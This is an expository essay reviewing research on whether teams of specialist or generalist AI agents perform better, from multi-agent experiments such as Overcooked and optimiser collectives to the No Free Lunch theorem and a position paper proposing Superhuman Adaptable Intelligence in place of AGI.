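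One game tested whether crowding helps individuals explore. The agents are young clams that can swim until they settle, after which they stay put and collect food. Settling immediately gives a steady reward, but richer patches lie more than ten steps away. Agents that trained alone never learned to reach them, and agents with an added reward for curiosity found them only occasionally. In a crowd, clams whose shells touch get no food, so they spread out and eventually find the patches. Members of species trained this way swam to the patches even when they played alone. Through interaction, they had learned something they would probably not have found by themselves, although it was still a skill for the same game.

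Specialised populations emerged in another game, where agents eat two types of shrub. An agent earns more for each shrub of the same type it eats in a row, and its reward falls to the minimum when it switches. Each type of shrub also slows the growth of the other, so agents that eat one type help those that eat the other. According to Leibo and colleagues, a species that happened to favour one shrub early on specialised in it, and other species then did better by specialising in the other. Four species of 240 agents each earned more, in total and per agent, than a single species of 960.

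The designers had given specialists an advantage by directly penalising switching. The single species was also at a disadvantage because its one network had to learn both diets and how to decide which agent should follow which. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, sharing a network reduced the amount of experience needed. This is plausibly because hiders and seekers both have to find their way around and move objects, so practice in one role helps with the other. Separate specialists seem more useful when their jobs have little in common or interfere with each other.

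### Specialised conduct

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "decentralized ecosystem of contextually specialized systems". *Distributional AGI Safety*, which shares two authors with that paper, cites it among earlier work on distributed AI capabilities, but the quilt paper's argument is mostly about how AI systems should behave rather than what they can do. For example, a mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one for technical support. A system that serves both has to avoid offending anyone, so it becomes bland and does neither job as well as it could.

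Leibo and colleagues say this would be true even if one system had every cognitive ability needed in every context. They also accept that many specialised systems could branch off from one general model, whose provider would maintain basic safety rules for all of them. Their proposal is therefore compatible with a single general learner that takes on different roles.

It is less clear why one system couldn't adjust its own manner. Part of their answer is that AI systems often see only the text of a request and cannot tell who is asking or why. But they also propose giving systems more information about their surroundings, and a system with that information could joke with the comedy writer and stay formal with the customer. They also want many systems because communities disagree about how AI should behave and should be able to shape the systems they use, a reason that would still apply if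 one model could do everything.

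## Two experiments on teams of specialists and teams of generalists

Agents with the same abilities sometimes divide up a job, as the hiders did in hide-and-seek, and sometimes each do all of it. Two later experiments tested which conditions favour specialists and which favour generalists. One trained pairs of agents to cook together, and the other ran groups of abstract problem-solvers on 30 mathematical tasks. "Specialist" means something different in each experiment, which limits what we can conclude about intelligence from their results.

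### Earlier work on dividing labour

Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners*, a short paper first presented in 2019, describe agents that carry objects across an 8 × 8 grid. Carrying an object from the first area to the second is one task, and carrying it on to the third is another. Each agent learns separately and earns a reward for either task. Its specialisation is

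$$S_a = \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2},$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of times it did each task. An agent that does one task 90 times and the other 10 times scores 0.8, and an even split scores 0.

Two agents shared both tasks fairly evenly, but agents in a group of six specialised more. One of the two learning algorithms was unstable because all the agents stopped exploring on the same schedule and could no longer adapt to one another. The other was stable and showed the trend more clearly.

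Gasparrini and colleagues suggest that the agents, like ants, sacrifice "general cognitive abilities" for the efficiency of the group. But their index measures only what an agent did alongside five others. They report no test of whether a specialised agent could still do the other task alone.

Identical agents can also develop different specialities by luck. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, an agent that happens to win a few early rounds in one market condition develops expertise in it. Over 500 rounds, one agent's share for rising markets grew from 0.25 to 0.82, while others moved towards different conditions.

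Whether a team gains from such differences depends on how its work earns rewards. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give each agent one unit of effort to spread over several tasks. They compare the best team whose members all spread it the same way with the best team whose members can differ. Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, and the team's reward is the average of the two task scores:

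| What determines a task's score | Reward if both agents split their effort evenly | Reward if each agent takes one task |
|---|---|---|
| The largest effort by any one agent | 0.5 | 1 |
| The average effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The smallest effort by any one agent | 0.5 | 0 |

Guarding two doors is like the top row, because one committed guard per door is enough. If both agents have to help with every task, as when two people carry a piano, a team that specialises will fail. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that a team can gain from differences between its agents when the scoring of each task favours unequal efforts, but gains nothing from them when the scoring favours equal efforts.

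They also trained agents in simulated games of tag and football. Teams whose members had separate networks did better than teams that shared one, but this advantage disappeared when the agents could observe more of their surroundings. With enough information, copies of the same network could behave differently. A team may therefore need its members to behave differently without needing them to have different abilities.

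### Amdahl's law in a kitchen

How easily agents can work side by side also influences specialisation. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues studied this in *A Normative Account of Specialization* using Overcooked, a video game in which cooks fetch ingredients, put them in a pot and serve the soup in a bowl. Two cooks can each do every step, or one can fill the pots while the other serves.

The researchers measured specialisation by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' actions. Its standard form for two agents is

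$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P_1(a)\log_2\frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P_2(a)\log_2\frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}.$$

$P_1(a)$ and $P_2(a)$ are the shares of the time that each agent takes action $a$, and $M(a)$ is their average. The result is 0 if both agents have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no actions in common. If one cook spends 75 per cent of the time fetching and 25 per cent serving, and the other does the reverse, the result is 0.19. With a split of 90 and 10, it is 0.53. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a pair as specialists if the result is 0.5 or higher, so the two agents must divide the labour fairly sharply to qualify.

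To predict the result, they adapted Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a program runs on several processors. The gain is limited by the part of the program that processors cannot share. For cooks, the formula is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s(i)},$$

where $f(i)$ is subtask $i$'s share of the work when one cook does everything, and $s(i)$ is how many times faster that subtask goes when a second cook does it too. $S$ is the speed-up for the whole job.

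If 20 per cent of the work in a kitchen has to happen at a single stove, and a second cook doubles the speed of the rest, then $S$ = 1/(0.2/1 + 0.8/2) = 1.67, so two generalists working in parallel do well. If 80 per cent has to happen at the stove, $S$ = 1/(0.8/1 + 0.2/2) = 1.11, and the second cook spends most of the time waiting.

A low $S$ means that generalists get in each other's way, but it does not by itself show that specialists would do better. To estimate how fast specialists would be, suppose that one cook does all the work at the stove, the other does everything else, and handing over takes no time. The busier cook then sets the pace. In the second kitchen, this cook does 80 per cent of the work on each soup, so the two specialists make soup 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast as one cook working alone.

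| Share of the work at the stove | Speed-up from two generalists in parallel | Speed-up from one cook at the stove and one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.25 |

On these assumptions, specialists are faster once more than a third of the work is at the stove. But the formula also assumes that generalists never overlap their steps efficiently. If two versatile cooks took turns, with one chopping while the other is at the stove, they could match the specialists' speed-up of 1.25 in the last kitchen and reach 2 in the first. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles like this. It also leaves out the overhead of coordinating a larger team and assumes that all the agents are equally capable.

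A larger team also has more reason to divide its work, because it falls further short of its ideal speed-up. In the kitchen with 20 per cent of the work at the stove, six cooks give a speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/6) = 3, half of the ideal sixfold, whereas two cooks achieve 83 per cent of their ideal. This difference may be part of why Gasparrini's six agents specialised when two did not.

The researchers first checked the extremes on two standard tests: combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft, where any number of agents can act at once, and a simpler simulated world, where only one agent can use a given resource at a time. In both, the specialisation the researchers observed was close to the formula's prediction.

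### Three Overcooked experiments

The main experiment used 3,200 kitchens based on 14 floor plans. The kitchens differed in the number and position of their workstations and in the recipe, which needed one to three ingredients. In each kitchen, two agents with the same network design learned to cook together for 10 million time steps. The researchers repeated the training five times and kept the pair with the highest reward.

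Most pairs scored near one end of the specialisation scale or the other. About 75 per cent were specialists, and almost half of all pairs scored above 0.9. Another 22 per cent were almost pure generalists, with scores below 0.1. Specialisation averaged 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It rose from 0.61 in the most open kitchens to 0.86 in those with the tightest bottlenecks. Extra bowls or serving stations made no significant difference. Recipes with two ingredients led to more specialisation than those with one (0.73 against 0.54), but with three ingredients the average fell slightly, to 0.67.

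Pairs specialised less where the formula predicted a larger speed-up for generalists. The correlation averaged −0.49 across the 14 floor plans, ranging from −0.24 to −0.70, and was not significant in three of them. Using $S$ alone, a statistical classifier could tell specialist pairs from generalist pairs with 74.2 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing "specialist" every time. However, the researchers had set the classifier to give both groups equal weight, and the scores they report imply that it correctly identified about 72 per cent of specialist pairs and 78 per cent of generalist pairs, so the formula is informative but leaves much unexplained.

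It does not account for the size of the kitchen. Agents specialised more on larger grids, even after the researchers accounted for bottlenecks. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore kept every kitchen at 5 × 5 squares, with six layouts, one or two pots and four arrangements of workstations. The share of specialists fell to 58 per cent, the correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent.

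The number of pots again had a large effect. Specialisation averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. Five of the six layouts averaged between 0.30 and 0.40. The sixth, which had a long divider, averaged 0.75, and pairs in it earned less reward, about 12 compared with 18 in the others. The formula's success in this experiment therefore depends largely on the second pot and the long divider.

In the third experiment, the researchers enlarged a kitchen in seven steps without changing the best way to cook in it. In one version the agents had more space to explore, and in the other they had the same area as before, surrounded by empty space they could not enter. The researchers ran each combination of size, recipe and version ten times.

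| Recipe and kitchen | Average specialisation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three onions, smallest kitchen | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Three onions, largest, more room to explore | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Three onions, largest, same room to explore | 0.71 | 6.5 |
| One onion, smallest kitchen | 0.75 | 24.8 |
| One onion, largest, more room to explore | 1.00 | 24.3 |
| One onion, largest, same room to explore | 0.58 | 26.3 |

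For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to do the whole job (a specialisation of 0). Agents in larger kitchens became specialists anyway, and their rewards fell by half. A specialist's role is easier to find by trial and error because it involves only part of the kitchen and a few of the steps. Mieczkowski and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the training method, which settles on specialists when generalists are harder to train.

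The pattern is noisier than these averages suggest. Specialisation tended to rise with kitchen size when pairs had more room to explore. With the same room, pairs were more specialised in every enlarged kitchen than in the smallest, but there was no steady trend. The specialisation averages also exclude pairs that never learned to do anything useful, so at some sizes they cover as few as five of the ten runs. With one-onion soup, larger kitchens did not reliably reduce the reward.

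Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about arguments from observed specialisation, such as the white paper's appeal to specialised systems in nature. Agents may divide a job because that is the best way to do it, or because it was the easiest arrangement to learn. *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) asks how much optimisation specialists in robot teams need before they outperform generalists. It cites earlier work in which a swarm of identical robots evolved a division of labour. The researchers argued that specialisation emerges more easily when the behaviours for each subtask are already available. How much training agents need can therefore depend on what they already know, as well as on the size of their environment.

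### Roles and abilities

A specialist in the Overcooked study is an agent that settled into doing one part of a job. It had the same kind of network as its partner and could take the same actions. It may have failed to learn the other part, or it may have learned the whole job and left some of it to its partner. We can find out which by testing the agent alone, but not by measuring how much its actions diverge from its partner's.

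*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports tests of small language models trained to play Overcooked. In one layout, both agents had learned the whole task, although together they looked like a specialist and an idle partner. About 69 per cent of the first agent's choices were to load onions, and 72 per cent of the second's were to wait. When the researchers ran each agent alone in the same kitchen, the first delivered four soups and the second delivered two.

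In another layout, Forced Coordination, the trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries, but neither agent could deliver anything alone. A barrier keeps each cook from reaching everything needed for a soup, so even a perfect cook would fail without a partner. The agents therefore depend on each other in that kitchen, but the result is little evidence of what each could learn elsewhere.

Language models in larger teams can also have different roles without having different abilities. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training one model to assign copies of itself to different roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) finds that assigned roles make agents specialise but don't improve the team's first answer.

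Agents that refuse to leave their roles can reduce a team's output. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen where agents follow fixed rules and some decline any task outside their expertise. When every agent did this, the team completed significantly fewer meals. An agent that would only grill stood idle while others needed help. The agents also split into clusters by speciality and worked only within them. Specialists that looked for suitable work recovered some of the loss.

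Agents in these kitchens made onion soup, which several agents can prepare at once, and steak, which requires a fixed sequence of steps. Larger teams made more soup when communication was easy, though each extra agent helped less. Teams made steaks faster when communication was difficult, because this kept agents from forming teams larger than the job could use. Both results fit the reasoning behind Amdahl's law. The penalty for refusing work is also compatible with the Overcooked results, because the Overcooked agents had learned roles to suit their kitchen, while Panny and colleagues assigned traits at random.

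### Thirty tasks for groups of optimisers

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent a "specialist" if it can interpret few of the other agents. The agents are simple search algorithms. A group of 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents controls 32 numbers, so each member of a group of eight controls four. A task is a formula that turns the 32 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. At each step, every agent searches for better values for its own numbers, and then all the agents change their numbers at once.

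An agent judging a possible change can consider only its own numbers and those of agents it can interpret. The researchers represent this as a network in which a tie connects two agents that understand each other. If the network has no ties, all the agents are pure specialists, and if every pair is tied, they are all generalists. The researchers compared 18 kinds of network on 30 tasks in about 1.7 million simulations.

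For example, if the group's score is the average of all 32 numbers, an agent with no ties tries to raise the average of its own four. This also raises the group's average, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the others. If the score instead depended on everyone choosing the same number, an agent with no ties would not know which number to choose.

Specialists in this study are no better than generalists at any part of the work, unlike a heart surgeon, who has given up breadth for depth. Every agent in a comparison uses the same search method, but a specialist has access to less information about its colleagues, so any advantage it has must come from ignoring them.

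The properties of the network had little effect on performance on average across all the tasks, about 0.07 standard deviations. The average effect rose to 0.33 when Meluso and colleagues separated the tasks by what made them difficult. The table gives their estimates for three properties. Density is the share of possible ties that exist, decentralisation is how evenly influence is spread across the network, and path length is the average number of ties on the shortest route between two agents.

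| What the task demands | Density | Decentralisation | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating new solutions | +0.87 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Choosing among options | +0.97 | +1.10 | −0.44 |
| Coordinating decisions | +1.60 | +1.84 | −0.94 |
| Negotiating between competing aims | −0.55 | −0.68 | +0.24 |

Groups with many generalists did better at generating, choosing and coordinating. Groups negotiated better in sparse networks where a few generalists connected the specialists. Meluso and colleagues suggest that negotiating agents who all understand one another may settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones. When coordinating, each agent needs to know what its neighbours are doing so that it can adjust.

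These figures probably do not isolate the effect of changing the network, because each is the sum of the network property's average effect, the effect of the task's difficulty, and the interaction between the two. If all groups find negotiation hard, that alone will lower every figure in the negotiation row. A comparison of particular networks supported the general pattern, except that complete networks, the densest of all, did worse than expected at coordinating and better than expected at negotiating. The estimates also exclude groups with disconnected agents, because path length is undefined for those groups, so they do not cover teams made up entirely of specialists.

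### Wide and narrow search

The study's other main comparison does include teams of pure specialists. It varied how far agents could search at each step, as a percentage of each number's full range. The results below are for groups of eight, averaged over the tasks.

| Search limit per step | Score, pure specialists | Score, pure generalists | Steps taken, specialists | Steps taken, generalists |
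|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11 | 14 |
| ±1% | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76 | 59 |
| ±0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97 | 91 |

Specialists scored 6.7 per cent higher than generalists with the wide search and finished sooner. Generalists scored 7.3 per cent higher with the narrow search and were slightly faster. With the intermediate search, specialists found better solutions but took longer.

Meluso and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing a task to a landscape in which height is the score. An agent that can search only a tiny area sees something close to a smooth slope and mainly has to work out which way is up. Information about other agents' numbers helps it estimate that direction better. An agent that searches a wide area faces many separate peaks and has to sample them. Each neighbour it considers adds variables. If every variable had ten possible values, four variables would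 have 10,000 combinations, and 32 would have 10³². With a fixed amount of computing, the specialist can search its smaller space more thoroughly.

That account is plausible but may be incomplete, because, as the study describes its method, each agent chooses values only for its own numbers. Interference between agents could also contribute. Since they all move at once, a generalist plans its move using information that is out of date by the time it moves. This matters little if the others can change their numbers by only 0.1 per cent, but could matter a lot if they can change them by 10 per cent. Meluso and colleagues mention interference as a possible reason why complete networks sometimes do badly.

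The generalists' advantage in narrow search also depends on the time limit of 100 steps. At 0.1 per cent per step, an agent can move a number by at most a tenth of its range in a run. Many groups ran out of time before settling on a solution. Groups therefore scored higher if they headed in the right direction quickly. Longer runs might change the ranking, as the intermediate case suggests.

The difference between specialists and generalists was not gradual either. With wide search, only the group with no ties scored far above the complete network, and groups with some ties scored close to it. With narrow search, networks with about half of the possible ties reached 99.7 per cent of the complete network's score. A designer who wanted the benefits of shared information would not need every agent to understand every other.

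Two other search algorithms produced the same reversal. Agents that evaluated random samples did not show it, and more ties helped them when search was wide. The mechanism therefore seems to need agents that search strategically, but it is unclear how much of it applies to learning systems. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence that a team's value depends on how capable its members already are.

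These results do not depend on agents having narrow abilities. The researchers fixed each network for the whole run, so a generalist had to take its neighbours into account even when this made the search harder. An agent that could consult its neighbours during narrow search and ignore them during wide search should be able to match the better group in both. It would need a broad ability to interpret others and some judgement about when to use it. Meluso and colleagues note that adaptive networks often bring additional benefits, but they did not test any. Their agents also carry nothing over from one task to the next, so the experiment does not measure breadth of learning.

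AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II player, is their example of narrow and broad agents within one learning system. Its developers trained about 900 agents together. "Exploiter" agents practised against a limited set of strategies, while "main" agents faced a wide range of opponents and reached grandmaster level. The exploiters helped to supply an automatic curriculum, which produced a more versatile player, although it could still play only StarCraft II.

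## The proposal to replace AGI with adaptable specialists

Developers who want AGI would regard a system like AlphaStar, which is versatile but plays only one game, as unfinished. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 position paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, urges the field to stop aiming for AGI and to build systems that quickly learn to outperform people at particular tasks.

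### LeCun and Hassabis

The paper followed a public argument in December 2025. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is itself specialised. People play chess badly, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

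Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought human brains and large AI models came close to that. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary.

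Both men had a stake in the answer. LeCun had left Meta that November to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which develops an alternative to large language models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which LeCun preferred the name AMI to AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized". Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company in August 2026. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which he wrote that he had been working towards AGI his whole life.

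They agree on more than the exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, both said that current language models fall short of human-level intelligence. According to Kahn, the missing abilities Hassabis listed included learning from a few examples and learning continually. The position paper also makes learning the thing to measure.

### Chess and human blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues reject two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things. They reply that this adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in any task they choose. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is far weaker than a chess program that is not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. People are best at tasks that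 helped their ancestors survive, and they fail to notice the rest. Chess feels harder to them than walking, yet engineers found it much easier to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

Carlsen's example shows a limit on how well people can do one task, not on how many tasks they can learn. The two are connected only through the level of skill that counts as having learned a task. Almost anyone can learn chess if that means playing a sound game, but nobody can if it means matching the best program. By the stricter standard, today's best program will also be bad at chess once somebody writes a better one.

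Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis's point about computability. They argue that even if a brain could in principle run any program, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Counting the possible functions supports this. A function that turns $n$ yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer can be written as a table with $2^n$ entries, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. There are 256 for three inputs, and for ten inputs the number has 309 digits. Most of these functions have no pattern, so storing one means storing nearly its whole table, which takes about 140 terabytes for 50 inputs.

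But every physical system fails this test, including any that Goldfeder and colleagues might build. The count shows that no physical system is universal, and Hassabis had not claimed otherwise. It cannot show whether people are more general than pigeons or less general than some future machine.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Much of the paper's case depends on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Their theorem is about search algorithms, which look for a good option by trying different options one at a time. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

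$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Here $f$ is a problem, meaning a table that gives the value of every option, and $d_m$ is the list of values the algorithm finds in its first $m$ tries. The sum covers every possible problem. If all problems count equally, no algorithm finds good options sooner on average than any other, so picking options at random works as well as any other method.

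Wolpert had proved a similar result for prediction a year earlier, and a small case shows why it holds. If a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C, there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the values at A and B and has to predict the value at C.

| Values at A and B | Functions that fit | Prediction of the rule "C equals B" | Prediction of the rule "C differs from B" |
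|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, one of the two functions has a 0 at C and the other has a 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every possible rule, including these two, is therefore right for four of the eight functions.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in general that with $n$ inputs, $k$ possible values and $m$ values already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible value at any unseen input. They then prove the same thing about learning to learn. If every sequence of functions is equally likely, a learner that has seen all the values of a hundred functions of this kind gains nothing from that experience, because the next function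 is still equally likely to be any of the eight.

Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, so a truly general AI is not feasible. The first claim is correct, but a specialised rule also scores one half over all eight functions. A specialist does better only when somebody knows which functions are likely to come up, and a general learner could use the same knowledge. The theorem therefore implies that some range of problems must be chosen, but gives no reason to choose a narrow one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that any claim that a system learns generally presupposes some structured range of tasks. A claim that it learns quickly does too, so the new target needs a restricted range as much as AGI does.

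### Real problems share structure

The theorem gives every function the same weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that simple patterns are far more common in real problems than this equal weighting would allow. Suppose the constant functions 000 and 111 each come up 35 per cent of the time, and the other six come up 5 per cent of the time each. The rule "C equals B" is right for 000, 111, 011 and 100, so it is now right 80 per cent of the time, while the rule "C differs from B" is right only 20 per cent of the time. If constant functions are also more common in both medicine and weather forecasting, one rule will do well in both.

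Goldblum and colleagues first checked whether real data have such patterns. Random labels can't be compressed much, but the researchers compressed the labels of several image datasets, and of most tabular datasets they tested, to well below the size that random labels would need.

They also tested a convolutional network, which is designed for images and assumes that nearby pixels are related. They turned each row of data tables from fields such as click prediction and airline delays into a small picture with one pixel per column. The networks classified these pictures well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. According to the researchers' mathematics, a preference for simple solutions was enough on its own to guarantee most of this performance. Language models showed the same preference. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas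 behind them became more complex. Even untrained networks with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance.

One might still expect a person to have to pick the right specialised method for each set of data. Goldblum and colleagues reply that software can do this by testing many candidate models on fresh examples. With $M$ candidates and $n$ examples, the winner's true error rate exceeds its measured one by at most

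$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta$. For 20,000 examples and 99 per cent certainty, the limit is 1.1 percentage points with one candidate, 2.4 points with 100 million and 3.2 points with 10 million billion. (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4 for 100 million.) The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so considering more of them adds little risk of choosing badly. It does add computing, and Goldblum and colleagues call the version with 100 million models impractical.

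A more practical experiment combined two image-recognition networks. The smaller network did better on small collections of images, and the larger did better on a big one. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty that favoured the smaller network unless the data required the larger one, performed well on collections of both sizes.

This reply shows that one learner can do well in many fields, but not that it would be the best in each. Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers, the design behind most language models, fail some simple problems because they do only limited computation on each input. How simple a pattern is also depends on the language used to describe it, which is again the problem of the reference machine.

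Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, who also worked on universal intelligence, try to address this by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They prove that an ideal learner of this kind can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. On this account, a protein specialist outperforms the ideal learner because it has more information about proteins, and it would lose its advantage if the ideal learner had the same information. But the ideal learner needs unlimited computing power, which real systems lack, so the case for specialists has to depend on limited resources.

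### Finite energy and interference

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a finite set of tasks than by spreading its effort over infinitely many. If the system divides 1,000 units of energy equally among ten tasks, each gets 100 units. With a million tasks, each gets a thousandth of a unit, and the share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

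This assumes that learning one task contributes nothing to the next. Suppose instead that each task needs $s$ units of learning shared by all the tasks and $c$ units of its own. Separate specialists for $N$ tasks need $N(s + c)$ units in total, while one learner needs $s + Nc$ because it learns the shared part once. The table shows the totals for ten tasks that would each take 100 units alone.

| Common part | Own part | Ten separate specialists | One learner | Extra cost per task at which the advantage disappears |
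|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 910 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 550 | 45 |
| 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 190 | 81 |

The last column accounts for interference between tasks. If sharing adds $x$ units to the resources each task requires, the single learner still uses fewer resources overall as long as $x$ is less than $s(N-1)/N$. The choice therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common and how much they interfere, and researchers can measure both.

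The energy argument holds for an infinite list of tasks, because one learner's total energy use still rises with every task. It is much weaker against AGI as people usually define it, since human tasks are limited in number and have a lot in common. Even with an infinite list, a learner could give every task some energy by spending half on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, much as Legg and Hutter's weights decrease.

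The table also assumes that both sides do the same jobs. A single specialist that received all 1,000 units for one task would probably beat the general learner at it. Goldfeder and colleagues make this comparison when they say that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a protein-folding specialist at folding proteins. The comparison is fair for a laboratory that needs only protein structures, but not for a company with a hundred different jobs to fill.

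The more specific worry is interference. When one network trains on several tasks, a change that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w+1)^2$ on task B. Two separate models could set $w$ to 1 for A and −1 for B and make no errors. A shared model has the lowest total error at $w = 0$, where its error is 1 on each task. But if the shared model also receives a signal $t$ that is 1 during task A and −1 during task B, and uses $wt$ in place of $w$, setting $w$ to 1 solves both tasks. The conflict in this example therefore came from the lack of an input identifying the task.

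Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this, writing that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example through dedicated parts. They count models that send each query to a specialised part as evidence for their view. A defender of general intelligence could count the same models as single general learners.

They add that planning in arbitrary environments can require impossible amounts of computing, which a specialised agent avoids by limiting the environments it has to handle. But these results concern the worst cases. Like people, a general planner can solve the ordinary cases and fail at the rest.

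### Trade-offs in evolution

The paper's last argument comes from biology. An organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, so selection tends to favour organisms that closely fit local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same process in markets, where firms that perform too poorly disappear. They expect customers to abandon AI models that are too costly or too inaccurate at the jobs that matter.

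Trade-offs of this kind are severe in bodies, because a bird's beak cannot be both short and long. They are weaker in learning. A plumber who takes up French still knows how to fix a boiler, though the lessons take time. The positive correlations between people's test scores are also evidence against a general trade-off between mental skills. Evolution also produced humans, whose niche rewards learning new things. In markets, a firm can sell a narrow product that runs on a broad model, so competition may specialise products without specialising the systems behind them.

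In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in a huge population has a built-in function and survives a day only if the function gives the right answer to that day's test. If the first generation contains every possible function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can fit creatures to a niche only if the starting population is already biased towards functions that suit the world. Evolution therefore depends on the same kind of shared structure that allows one learner to do well in many fields.

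### A target based on learning speed

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must do tasks or be able to learn them, and by whether those include all possible tasks, all human tasks, or only the important ones. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find fault with every definition they examine.

| Definition | Main objection |
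|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| *A Definition of AGI*: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human thought is not general |
| Hassabis: doing nearly any cognitive task that people can do | Not consistent, because it leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
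| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks | Not consistent, because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not possible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

Three of these five objections are to the word "general" and would disappear if the definitions used a different name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when they describe the goal of a whole field.

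The proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The measure of this intelligence is how quickly the system acquires new skills and learns new tasks.

This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since it covers every human task at a superhuman level and adds others. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it feasible because the system only has to be able to learn each task, and because useless tasks do not count. But defenders of AGI can make the same two allowances, and *What General Intelligence Requires* already defines general intelligence by what a system can learn. The range of tasks is also unclear, because the formal definition includes any task people can do, while the paper's summary includes anything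 important that they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to define usefulness, which leaves open the weights that can decide which system ranks higher.

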